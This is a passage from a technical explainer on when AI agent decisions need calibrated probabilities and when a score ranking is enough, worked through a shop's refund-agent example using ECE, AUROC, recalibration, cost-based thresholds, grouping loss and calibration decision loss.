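# Which AI Decisions Need Calibrated Probabilities and Which Need Only Rankings

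## Scores, rankings and calibrated probabilities

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps, such as reading a request, looking things up, calling other software and acting. Because agents make mistakes, many of them estimate how likely a planned action is to be right and act more cautiously when the estimate is low. These estimates can be good in two separate ways. They are calibrated if they match how often the actions turn out right, so that about 80% of the actions given 0.8 are right. They rank well if right actions tend to get higher numbers than wrong ones. Some decisions go wrong without calibrated estimates, while others need only a good ranking.

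AI agents already handle customer refunds. *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services has added agents for this work to its customer-service software. Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $60 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's agent reads the order record, the customer's photograph and the refund policy, drafts a decision to pay, and computes a score of 0.82 for the claim that the refund is due.

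The agent can use a number like that in five different decisions. It can abstain, leaving the request open without sending a decision. It can hand the case to a clerk or to a larger, more expensive model, and then the error rate of that clerk or model matters too. It can ask the customer a question, which causes a delay. On a day with 400 requests and clerks who have time to check 50, it has to allocate the clerks' time, and the scores determine which 50 requests they see. Finally, it can escalate a case, perhaps to the fraud team if the photograph matches one from an earlier claim. The score used for escalation is for a different event, fraud. Fraud is rare, so nearly all of these scores should be close to zero.

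A single score is not always enough to choose the right response. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, whereas a missing fact calls for a lookup or a handover. The same score of 0.82 could result from a vague complaint or from a policy clause that the model has never seen.

### Definitions, with small numbers

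A score is a number that a system assigns to a case to express how likely an outcome is. It need not be a true probability, and for some purposes it need not lie between 0 and 1. The ranking is the order in which the scores place the cases. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores does not change the ranking. For example, if three requests score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, squaring gives 0.81, 0.64 and 0.25, and the order stays the same. The cut-off is the score at which the action changes. A shop that pays whenever the score reaches 0.8 could square every score, move the cut-off to 0.64 and pay the same customers. The cut-off therefore depends on the scale of the scores, unlike the decision threshold, which is the true probability at which two actions are equally good given their gains and losses.

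Calibration concerns the scale itself. Write Y = 1 if the refund is due and Y = 0 if it is not, and let s be the score. The scores are calibrated if

Pr(Y = 1 | s = p) = p

for every value p that the score takes. Among 100 requests with a score of 0.8, then, 80 refunds are due. For scores that miss this mark, the calibration curve describes how far off they are: it is the function that gives, for each stated score, the frequency with which the outcome in fact occurs. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) contains a good specimen, from a language model that forecasts events and states a probability with each answer. Below 0.5 the stated probabilities nearly matched the outcomes. Above 0.5 they were too high. Answers at 0.75 were right 44% of the time, and answers at 0.93 were right 70% of the time. Since 70% is more than 44%, the higher number did mark the safer group of answers;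 it was the scale that was wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the curve down to one figure, the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency. To compute it, one sorts the N cases into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin b between the average score and the frequency of the outcome, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the cases, n_b / N:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |frequency in b − average score in b|

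Suppose 60 refund requests score 0.9 and refunds are due on 48 of them, a frequency of 0.80, while 40 requests score 0.6 and refunds are due on 26, a frequency of 0.65. The gaps between score and frequency are 0.10 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of requests gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Lin and colleagues warn that ECE changes with the number of bins and how they are drawn, sometimes enough to change which method scores best.

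The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. If three refunds that are due score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two that are not due score 0.8 and 0.3, the due refund scores higher in four of the six possible pairings, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Uninformative scores give 0.5, and scoring every positive case above every negative one gives 1. Squaring all five refund scores would leave the AUROC unchanged because their order would stay the same.

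For agents, one must also specify whether a score is for a single step or the whole task. Suppose the refund agent must find the right order and then apply the right policy, and each step succeeds half the time, so a score of 0.5 on each step is calibrated. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.25 for the whole task. But the true probability is 0.5 if the steps always succeed or fail together, and 0 if one succeeds exactly when the other fails. Lin and colleagues use this construction, with one coin toss deciding both steps, to prove that calibrated step scores do not always multiply into a calibrated task score.

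### Two models that fail in opposite ways

A model can have either calibration or good ranking without the other. For example, two models might each decide 1,000 refund requests and get 700 right, where the score is now the estimated chance that the decision is right.

Suppose two models are each right on 70% of decisions. Model A gives every decision a score of 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every decision is tied. Model B gives each right decision 0.99 and each wrong one 0.98. It ranks right decisions above wrong ones every time, so its AUROC is 1, but it is badly overconfident, with an average score of 0.987. Its ECE is 0.30 if the two scores go into separate bins.

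A shop that wants to stop bad decisions should use Model B and send every decision that scores below 0.985 to a clerk. That catches all 300 errors and sends the clerk no correct decisions. With Model A, a cut-off can only let everything through or stop everything. But if the finance department wants to know how much money to set aside for errors, at $60 each, Model A's scores imply the correct figures of 300 errors and $18,000, while Model B's imply 13 errors and $780.

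Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. If a model gives its right decisions 0.99 and its wrong ones 0.98, anyone with a modest number of graded cases can see the pattern and replace the scores with 1 and 0. Model A gives every decision 0.7, so separating its right decisions from its wrong ones requires new information about the cases.

An earlier version of this example appears in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), which compares two hypothetical stock-market models. One is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.95. The other is right only 40% of the time but reports 0.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong, so an investor who skips every 0.4 never loses with it. AUROC shows this advantage, but ECE and several other standard measures do not.

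Real scores can come close to Model A. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to state its confidence on about 12,000 multiple-choice exam questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.809 and an ECE of 0.076. They then applied histogram binning, which sorts the scores into bins and replaces each score with the frequency of right answers in its bin. This reduced the ECE to 0.004 but also lowered the AUROC to 0.575, because it pulled nearly all the scores toward the model's average accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026) also warns about a model that reports average accuracy for every case, and gives this as a reason to report AUROC alongside ECE.

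The reverse happened when Zhang and colleagues gave the same model programming problems. Agreement between ten sampled programs ranked the model's solutions better than its stated confidence did (AUROC 0.742 against 0.587) but was much worse calibrated (ECE 0.335 against 0.109). One property also can't be safely inferred from the other. Across 523 image classifiers, Galil and colleagues found that better ranking was only moderately associated with better calibration (rank correlation of −0.44 between AUROC and ECE). Within one family of 28 models, the correlation was +0.76, meaning that models that ranked better tended to be worse calibrated.

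Calibration is a property of groups of cases, so different sets of scores can be perfectly calibrated for the same cases. Suppose that half of the shop's requests come from long-standing customers, whose refunds are due 90% of the time, and half from new accounts, whose refunds are due 50% of the time. Scoring every request 0.7 is calibrated, and so is scoring the first group 0.9 and the second 0.5. Jessica Hullman emphasizes this in a 2024 blog post on calibration and decision-making, and concludes that we can learn nothing from calibration about how good individual decisions are. She does grant that someone who knows nothing about a case except its calibrated score can do no better than take that score at face value.

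### Where an agent's scores come from

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a program can turn those probabilities into a score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one version, in which the program averages the ten digits that could follow "0." in the model's confidence statement, weighted by their probabilities. Probabilities of 0.2 on seven, 0.5 on eight and 0.3 on nine give a score of 0.81. Most leading commercial models do not expose these probabilities. A simpler method is to have the model state its confidence, in words or as a number. This works for any kind of output and takes almost no extra computing, though the Zhang paper describes such statements as systematically overconfident. A third method, which takes more computing, is to run the same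 request several times, perhaps ten, and use the share of runs that reach the same answer. This suits short answers, but two long programs rarely match exactly, and repeating a thirty-step task ten times is impractical. The remaining option is a separate predictor that learns from past cases with known outcomes. It can be a small classifier that uses the language model's internal activations, or a lookup like the one Zhang and colleagues built, which finds the 50 most similar past cases and counts how often the model was right.

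A separate predictor can improve calibration without improving ranking. In the forecasting experiment, the classifier trained on the model's activations had almost the same AUROC as the model's stated probabilities (0.756 against 0.758) but a lower ECE (0.044 against 0.093).

### Recalibration and what it does to the order

Recalibration leaves a trained model unchanged and corrects its scores with a function fitted to labelled cases, preferably cases not used in training. Isotonic regression and temperature scaling are two standard methods.

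Isotonic regression estimates the calibration curve by assuming only that it never falls as the score rises. Suppose five graded cases have scores of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 and outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The outcome drops between 0.65 and 0.75, so the procedure pools those two cases and gives both their average outcome, 0.5. The estimates are then 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. On a longer list, pooling continues until the estimates never drop. The result is a step function, and a new case gets the value of the step its score falls on.

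Since the fitted curve never falls, this method cannot lift a lower-scoring case above a higher-scoring one. It does create ties, as between 0.65 and 0.75 here, which is a problem if 80 requests share the top value and the clerks have time for only 50. The loss in ranking quality is usually small. On Gemini's exam answers, isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.076 to 0.039, while the AUROC went from 0.809 to 0.807. The order is guaranteed only if the method works on one score per case. An older method for classifiers with many classes fits a separate curve to each class, and *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) documents that this can reorder the classes and so change the model's answer.

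Temperature scaling works one stage earlier, on the raw outputs z_k that a classifier computes for each class k before it turns them into probabilities. It divides all of them by one positive number T, the temperature:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

To find T, one tries values on the labelled cases and keeps the one that gives the true classes the highest average log probability. A T above 1 makes the model less confident, and a T below 1 makes it more confident. The predicted class never changes, because dividing all the outputs by the same positive number keeps the largest output largest.

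Changing the temperature can change how cases rank by top probability when there are three or more classes, but not when there are two, because the top probability then depends only on the difference between the two outputs. Suppose the refund agent chooses between paying, replacing and refusing, and its outputs are (2, 0, 0) for one request and (1.2, 0, −5) for another. At T = 1 the top probabilities are 0.79 and 0.77. At T = 2 they are 0.58 and 0.63, so the order reverses. The first request's top probability falls further because it has two plausible alternatives that gain from the higher temperature, while the second request has only one.

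Such swaps have little effect when there are few classes. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* reports that temperature scaling raised the AUROC from 0.844 to 0.845 for a text classifier with three classes, but from 0.805 to 0.859 for an image classifier with 1,000. Galil and colleagues likewise found that it improved the ranking of most of their image classifiers, though models that needed a T above 1 tended to get worse. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), by contrast, temperature scaling lowered the ECE on two smaller image collections but brought the model no closer to the results of a perfect ordering. Only methods that rank the cases afresh, such as averaging several models, did so. Better ranking is therefore a by-product of temperature scaling and has to be checked for on the model being used. This check is unnecessary for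 an agent with a single score for "right or wrong", because with two classes one fixed temperature stretches or shrinks the scale without changing the order of the cases.

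## How to tell whether a decision needs probabilities or only an order

A decision needs only a ranking if applying the same strictly increasing function to every score, with the rest of the decision rule unchanged, can never change an action. Squaring is a convenient function to try first. Suppose the shop's clerks check the 50 lowest-scoring of the day's 400 requests. Squaring the scores leaves the same 50 at the bottom, as does any other strictly increasing function, so this rule works equally well with badly miscalibrated scores. But suppose the agent pays whenever the score reaches 0.8. Squaring turns a score of 0.85 into 0.72, so the agent no longer pays that customer.

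If squaring every score changes an action, the decision needs more than a ranking. Another order-preserving function might change an action even when squaring doesn't, so it is safer to look at the rule itself. A rule that only compares scores with each other needs only their order. A rule usually needs more if it compares a score with a number fixed in advance, multiplies scores by amounts of money, or depends on the gap between the two best scores. Even for the same requests, choosing which 50 to check needs only an order, but deciding whether to pay for 50 checks or 80 depends on how many errors the extra 30 would catch, which can't be determined from the order alone.

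### The decision threshold for two actions

Where a rule has a fixed cut-off, the right place for it depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard derivation for two actions and two outcomes. Let action 1 be paying the refund and action 0 refusing it, let outcome 1 mean that the refund is due, and write U_ij for the utility of action i when the outcome is j. If the refund is due with probability p, the expected utilities are

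pay: p × U_11 + (1 − p) × U_10

refuse: p × U_01 + (1 − p) × U_00

Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the decision threshold:

t* = (U_00 − U_10) / (U_00 − U_10 + U_11 − U_01)

The numerator is the loss from paying a refund that is not due. The denominator, written U_Δ, is that loss plus the loss from refusing a refund that is due. U_Δ sets the scale of what is at stake.

Refunding the $60 kettle costs the shop $60 whether or not the refund is due, so U_11 and U_10 are both −60. Refusing a refund that is not due costs nothing, so U_00 is 0. Suppose that when the agent refuses a refund that is due, the customer complains, the shop pays the $60 after all, and the complaint takes up $15 of staff time. Then U_01 is −75, U_Δ = 60 + 15 = 75, and t* = 60/75 = 0.8. At that probability, refusing has an expected cost of 0.8 × $75 = $60, the same as paying.

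Doubling both losses would leave the threshold at 0.8, because only their ratio matters. Elkan writes that the four numbers leave a single degree of freedom for the decision. Both losses must be positive. If refusing a due refund caused the shop no loss, it should refuse every request and would need no score.

### What miscalibration costs

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, worked out how much utility a decision loses when it treats miscalibrated scores as true probabilities. Let c(s) be the value of the calibration curve at score s. If the agent acts whenever s reaches t*, its regret from miscalibration on those cases is

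U_Δ × |c(s) − t*| if s and c(s) fall on different sides of t*, and 0 otherwise.

An error in the stated score can cause a loss only when the stated and corrected scores are on different sides of the threshold, because otherwise they lead to the same action. When the scores are on different sides, the agent takes the worse action, and the loss is proportional to the distance between the true frequency and the threshold. The rule's regret is the average loss over all cases, including those where the loss is zero.

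Suppose the refund agent is as overconfident as the forecasting model in the previous section, which was right 44% of the time when it gave a probability of 0.75 and 70% of the time when it gave 0.93. The threshold for refunding the kettle is 0.8. The agent refuses a request that scores 0.75, which is also the right action at 44%, so the error of 31 percentage points loses no money. It pays a request that scores 0.93, although it should refuse at 70%, so the error of 23 points loses $75 × 0.10 = $7.50 on average. ECE would count both errors, and would give the harmless one more weight if the two scores were equally common.

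### Moving the cut-off

A shop that finds this error can recalibrate the scores or keep them and move the cut-off. Suppose refunds are due on 80% of the requests that score 0.96. If the calibration curve never falls, requests above 0.96 are due at least 80% of the time and requests below it at most 80%, so paying from 0.96 upward is the best the shop can do with these scores. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove more generally that if the curve never falls, putting the cut-off at the score where it reaches t* removes all the regret from miscalibration, as recalibration does. Elkan had already recommended looking for a better cut-off empirically when using naive Bayes classifiers, an older kind of model whose probabilities tend to be too extreme but whose ranking tends to be right.

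If the curve dips, no single cut-off is enough. Suppose refunds are due on 82% of requests that score 0.7, 75% of those that score 0.8 and 88% of those that score 0.9. If the agent should pay only when the probability that a refund is due is above 80%, it should pay requests that score 0.7 or 0.9 and refuse those that score 0.8. Recalibration can achieve this only if the method allows the curve to fall, as histogram binning does but isotonic regression does not.

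An experiment with a language model shows how much the position of the cut-off can matter. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 trivia questions, then scored each answer by the probability the model gave to "True" over "False" when asked whether it was correct. The system showed an answer only if its score exceeded a threshold, set at 0.65 in one test and 0.85 in another. At a threshold t, a right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t, and a withheld one earned zero. With raw scores, the system showed 71% of its answers and averaged −0.075 per question, worse than showing none. The researchers then fitted a two-parameter recalibration on 500 other questions with known answers. This didn't change the order of the scores, so AUROC stayed at 0.779, but the system now showed 20% of its answers and averaged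 +0.024. Moving the cut-offs on the raw scores to the matching points would have produced the same actions.

But the ranking alone doesn't reveal those points, so someone has to find them. Placing one cut-off requires one correct point on the calibration curve, and estimating that point requires labelled cases. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore say the two remedies take equal effort. This slightly overstates the effort of moving a single cut-off, because the curve can be wrong everywhere else, but someone still has to grade the cases near the cut-off. With 100 graded requests that score about 0.96, an observed frequency of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

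In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) measured how many labels recalibration takes for OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, when it answers factual questions with a threshold of 0.75. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 3, and an abstention earned nothing. Treating the model's raw self-assessment as a probability gave −0.887 points per question. Recalibrating it with 100 labelled questions raised the score to −0.042, still worse than never answering. The score was +0.023 with 200 labels and +0.036 with all 2,540. About 200 labels therefore gave most of the benefit, at least for questions similar to the labelled ones.

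### Why one cut-off is not enough when stakes differ

The shop also sells more than kettles. If an item costs x dollars and a wrongly refused refund still adds $15 of staff time, the threshold is x / (x + 15). On the same day the agent may handle refund requests for a $15 mug, a $135 coffee grinder and a $1,485 espresso machine, with thresholds of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99.

Suppose the agent uses the kettle's cut-off of 0.96 for all three products. That cut-off is right for the kettle, but too high for the mug and too low for the espresso machine. A mug request that scores 0.93 is due with probability 0.70. The agent refuses it, although it should pay anything above 0.5, and loses $30 × 0.20 = $6. An espresso machine request that scores 0.98 is due with probability 0.90. The agent pays it and loses $1,500 × 0.09 = $135.

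The shop could fit a separate cut-off for each of the three items. But with thousands of prices, finding the score that matches each threshold amounts to estimating the whole curve over that range. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that only calibrated scores avoid regret from miscalibration at every possible threshold. This is because any threshold between a score and the true probability leads to the wrong decision. If a score of 0.93 really means 0.70, that happens in this shop for every item priced between $35 and about $199.

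High thresholds are also the hardest to check. Among 100 graded requests, we would expect one refund that was not due if the true frequency is 99%, and three if it is 97%. Chance could easily account for that difference, yet mistaking 97% for 99% costs $30 per request on the espresso machine, because at 97% the agent should refuse.

Stakes vary similarly in Elkan's example of a bank that approves or refuses credit card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses it $20 if the payment is legitimate. The bank should therefore approve a $10 payment if the probability that it is legitimate is at least 0.60, but a $1,000 payment only if that probability is at least 0.96.

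There is little evidence that a language model will adjust its decisions when the prompt states the stakes. Moon stated the threshold to 12 versions of four small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, in the wrong direction. Even when the prompt stated the probability that the answer was correct, the models barely responded to the threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) likewise reports that models kept answering almost every question as the stated penalty for errors rose.

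Larger models may do somewhat better. Moon cites an earlier study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though all of them scored worse at 0.75 and 0.9 than they would have by never answering. Training can help too, but *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model meant to handle several, and it isn't practical to train a separate model for every penalty. It is simpler to have the language model supply a score, recalibrate it, and let ordinary software compare the result with the threshold. When Moon did this, the share of questions answered was 46% at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75, and 4% at 0.9.

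### Four levels of demand

We can classify decisions by which changes to the scores leave every action the same. The more such changes there are, the fewer requirements the scores must meet.

| Level of demand | Changes that leave every action the same | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Order only | Any strictly increasing change | Check the 50 lowest-scoring requests |
| Order with one fitted cut-off | Any strictly increasing change, if the cut-off moves with the scores | Pay or refuse when every item costs $60 |
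| Correct ratios between probabilities | Multiplying all scores by the same positive number | Choose 50 requests to check when prices differ |
| Correct probabilities over a range | None that moves a score across a threshold in use | Pay or refuse when prices run from $15 to $135 |

When cases compete for a fixed number of places and some are worth more than others, the ratios between their probabilities need to be correct, though the probabilities can all be too high or too low by the same factor. Suppose a clerk has time for one more check, and the agent's decision to pay has a 2% chance of being wrong on the espresso machine and a 20% chance on the grinder. The expected losses are 0.02 × $1,485 = $29.70 and 0.20 × $135 = $27, so the clerk should check the espresso machine. Halving both probabilities halves both losses and doesn't change the choice. Squaring them changes the losses to $0.59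 and $5.40, so the clerk would check the grinder instead.

When a decision needs probabilities that are correct over a range, the thresholds set that range. Prices from $15 to $135 produce thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. A score of 0.99 that really means 0.92 does no harm here, because both numbers are above every threshold. A score of 0.85 that really means 0.65 does harm for items whose thresholds fall between those two numbers.

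Whether a decision uses scores as probabilities or uses only their order can determine which of two models is better. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, compared a naive Bayes model with an AUROC of 0.79 and a decision tree with an AUROC of 0.67. When they treated the scores as probabilities and set the cut-off equal to the decision threshold, the decision tree had the lower average loss over all thresholds, at 0.231 against 0.328. They then used only the order of the scores, setting the cut-off so that the share of cases classed as positive matched the threshold, and naive Bayes had the lower loss, at 0.188 against 0.248.

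In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), Flores, Schiff and colleagues sort decisions similarly, by whether cases compete for a fixed number of places and whether the threshold is known in advance. They also had a language model review 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, where more than half of the papers used it. Accuracy corresponds to a single threshold of 0.5, which fits only decisions in which false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. Few papers used measures that average regret over many thresholds, such as the Brier score.

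### Grouping loss

Even perfect calibration leaves one source of regret. In the previous section, a calibrated score of 0.7 covered equal numbers of requests from long-standing customers (90% due) and new accounts (50% due). At the kettle's threshold of 0.8, the agent refuses all of them. Paying the long-standing customers would save $75 × 0.10 = $7.50 on each of their requests, or an average of $3.75 per request across both groups. Neither recalibrating the score nor changing the threshold can recover this money, because both treat equal scores alike.

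The variation of true probabilities among cases with the same score is the grouping loss. Writing q for the true probability of an individual case, given everything the system could know about it, the grouping loss at score s is

GL(s) = Var(q | score = s)

In the example it is 0.2² = 0.04. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a medical classifier that gives a group of people a 0.6 probability of cancer. The score is calibrated if 60% of the group have cancer, even if everyone in one half has it and only 20% of the other half do. In that case, the score's average squared error of 0.24 consists of a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.16, and 0.08 from chance that no model could remove.

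Nobody can observe q directly, so the paper estimates a lower bound on the grouping loss. It divides cases with the same score into regions by their other features and compares how often the outcome occurs in each. If a group with a score of 0.7 splits into halves with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss is at least 0.01. It may be larger, since q could also vary within each half.

Language models have this problem too. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and scored its confidence in each answer by how well it agreed with repeated answers. The overall calibration curve was close to perfect, but calibration varied by nationality. It was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Recalibrating each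 subgroup separately improved the scores.

How much a given grouping loss costs depends on where the threshold is. The true probabilities in a group may vary widely and still all lie on one side of it, in which case one action is right for everyone. In their 2025 paper, Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive bounds on the regret that remains after recalibration. With c for the calibrated probability and GL for the grouping loss at a given score, the regret is at least

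U_Δ × max(GL − V, 0), where V = (1 − c)(c − t*) if c ≥ t*, and V = c(t* − c) otherwise,

and at most

½ × U_Δ × (√(GL + (c − t*)²) − |c − t*|).

V is the largest variance the true probabilities can have without any of them crossing to the wrong side of the threshold, so any variance beyond V must cause regret. The upper bound assumes the true probabilities are spread in the way that causes the most regret for the same average and variance.

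The shop's mixed group of customers shows how the bounds move with the threshold:

| Item | Threshold | Lower bound | Actual regret per request | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 spoon set | 0.4 | $0 | $0 | $0.76 |
| $35 toaster | 0.7 | $2.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $60 kettle | 0.8 | $0 | $3.75 | $4.64 |

The grouping loss is 0.04 in every row. For the spoon set it does no harm, since the agent should pay both kinds of customer. For the toaster, the threshold is exactly at the group's average of 0.7, where grouping loss always does some harm. A calibration error that barely crosses the threshold does almost no harm, but one that crosses it by a wide margin does a lot. So near the threshold, separating the cases better usually matters more than correcting the scale, and far from it the reverse is true.

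### When recalibration is enough

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested whether these formulas predict which remedy will help. They applied six language classifiers that detect hate speech to 14 datasets, using 11 decision thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. For each combination, they estimated the regret from miscalibration and from grouping loss, then measured how much various remedies increased utility.

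The estimated regret from miscalibration predicted the gain from isotonic regression well (r² = 0.88, where 1 is a perfect linear relation). ECE and three other measures of calibration error predicted it very poorly, as one would expect if most calibration errors don't move a prediction across the decision threshold. The estimated regret from grouping loss predicted the additional gain from training further after recalibration less precisely, with an r² of about 0.5, compared with 0.1 or less for calibration error, AUROC and the Brier score. Some of that imprecision is unavoidable, because the true regret can vary within the bounds and the estimate captures only part of the grouping loss.

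Isotonic regression increased utility more than the four alternative recalibration methods, including the more sophisticated ones, and ran at least ten times faster. Retraining the classifier's last layer increased utility more than any recalibration method, and so did stacking, which trains a second model on the first one's score and its internal representation of the text. But stacking with boosted decision trees took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. The researchers' compromise, which recalibrates separately within regions of similar cases, took less time than stacking with boosted trees but increased utility less.

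These small classifiers made one yes-or-no decision at a time, so they were quite different from an agent built on a large language model. The trivia experiment by Terven and colleagues suggests that the same division applies to larger models. Recalibration with 500 labels improved the average result by 0.099 per question. The researchers then trained a separate selector on 8,000 labeled answers to judge correctness from the question and answer. This raised AUROC from 0.779 to 0.852 and improved the average result by a further 0.018. They gained nothing when they used the same 8,000 labels only to refit the scale of the old score, so the extra labels helped only when the system could learn something new about the cases.

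Most of the selector's extra coverage came at the threshold of 0.85, where the recalibrated scores had let through only 2 of 2,000 answers. The selector let through 21%, of which 89% were right. Several hundred good answers had the same scores as worse ones, so no recalibration could have separated them. Training one selector took less than 40 minutes on a single machine, so the second remedy was also quick here and needed little hardware.

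Perez-Lebel and colleagues recommend estimating both kinds of regret for a given decision before changing the model. If both are close to zero, the model needs no correction for that decision, however high its ECE. If miscalibration accounts for nearly all of the regret, recalibration is enough. If grouping loss dominates, one can weigh the expected gain from further training against the resources it takes and the risk of deploying a changed model. If the regret is small but the results still aren't good enough, the system needs better information about each case, such as the courier's damage report on the kettle.

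## How much calibration error a decision can bear

The regret formula for a single decision requires a known threshold. A company that builds a refund agent and sells it to hundreds of shops doesn't know their thresholds, which depend on each shop's prices and cost of handling complaints. Some shops will also use the scores for decisions the company didn't anticipate. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement "prediction as a service". The company can still make a guarantee about its scores, but the guarantee has to hold for whatever decision a buyer makes.

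### Swap regret

Someone trusts a forecast when they take the action that would be best if the forecast were the true probability. Swap regret measures how much they lose by doing so. For each action, we find the single action that would have given the best total result over all the occasions on which they took it. Swap regret is the total gain from making these replacements, averaged over all occasions.

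*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the decision to carry an umbrella. A forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on half of the days and 80% on the other half, and both figures are correct. A listener carries an umbrella when the forecast is above 50%, and earns 1 for a choice that suits the weather and 0 otherwise. The listener earns 0.8 on average. Leaving the umbrella at home on the 80% days would earn only 0.2 on those days, as would carrying it on the 20% days, so the swap regret is zero. But if it rains on only 30% of the days with an 80% forecast, leaving the umbrella at home on those days would earn 0.7 instead of 0.3. That gain of 0.4 applies to half of all days, so the swap regret is 0.2.

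Foster and Vohra proved in 1997 that forecasts are calibrated exactly when no decision-maker who trusts them has swap regret. Calibration rules out swap regret because if it rains on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, the best action for an 80% chance of rain is also the best action for those days. For the converse, suppose it rains on a fraction q of the days with a forecast of p, and a decision-maker must name a number a for a payoff of 1 − (a − y)², where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if not. Trusting the forecast, they name p, but naming q on those days would earn (p − q)² more on average. Every calibration error therefore lowers the average payoff of some possible decision-maker.

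### Calibration Decision Loss

In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) defined the Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) as the most that recalibration could add to anyone's average payoff, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1 and any number of actions. For other payoffs, the limit is the CDL times the difference between the best and worst outcomes, which is $75 for the kettle and $1,500 for the espresso machine. If the agent's CDL is 0.02, trusting its scores costs a shop, on average, at most $1.50 per kettle request and $30 per espresso machine request.

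Hu and Wu show that CDL and ECE constrain each other:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

The factor of 2 comes from the payoff scale. Acting on a miscalibrated score loses at most U_Δ times the gap between the score and the true frequency. With payoffs between 0 and 1, each of the two losses that make up U_Δ is at most 1, so U_Δ is at most 2. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) instead weights the two kinds of mistake by t and 1 − t, where t is the threshold. This makes U_Δ equal to 1, so the bound is the ECE itself.

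*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) also gives the bound as CDL ≤ ECE, but for payoffs between 0 and 1, and its own example contradicts that bound. In the example, the forecast is 50.01% on half of the days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always rains. Someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% is wrong every day and earns 0, while the opposite rule would earn 1. The CDL is therefore 1, while the ECE is 0.5001. The factor of 2 is necessary, and with it the bound is 1.0002, just above the CDL.

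The loss is usually much smaller than the upper bound. Suppose an agent's scores are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1 and every one is 0.1 too high. The ECE is 0.1, so the bound allows a CDL of up to 0.2. But for a threshold of 0.5, only scores between 0.5 and 0.6 lead to a wrong action, and many of those mistakes lose little because the true probability is close to 0.5. With the umbrella payoffs, the average loss would be about 0.011, and no other decision with payoffs between 0 and 1 would lose more. Hu and Wu used this gap to design a forecasting method for outcomes that an adversary picks one at a time. Its expected CDL after T rounds is at most of order log T / √T, while no method can guarantee that ECE shrinks that fast. Reporting only ECE may therefore make a usable agent look much worse than it is.

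### Small shifts, large losses

ECE can also jump when the scores barely change. Researchers therefore defined the distance from calibration, the smallest average change to the scores that would make them calibrated. It changes smoothly, and one can estimate it from a sample. But an example from Rossellini and colleagues shows that a small distance doesn't rule out large losses.

Suppose the shop receives 400 refund requests for a $45 lamp. A wrong refusal still costs $15, so the threshold is 45/60 = 0.75. Refunds are due on 300 of the requests, and the agent gives every request a score of 0.75, which is calibrated. Now lower the score to 0.749 on the 300 requests that are due and raise it to 0.751 on the 100 that are not. The distance from calibration is at most 0.001, but the agent now pays the 100 customers it should refuse and refuses the 300 it should pay. With Rossellini and colleagues'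 weights, the average loss is

0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 3/8,

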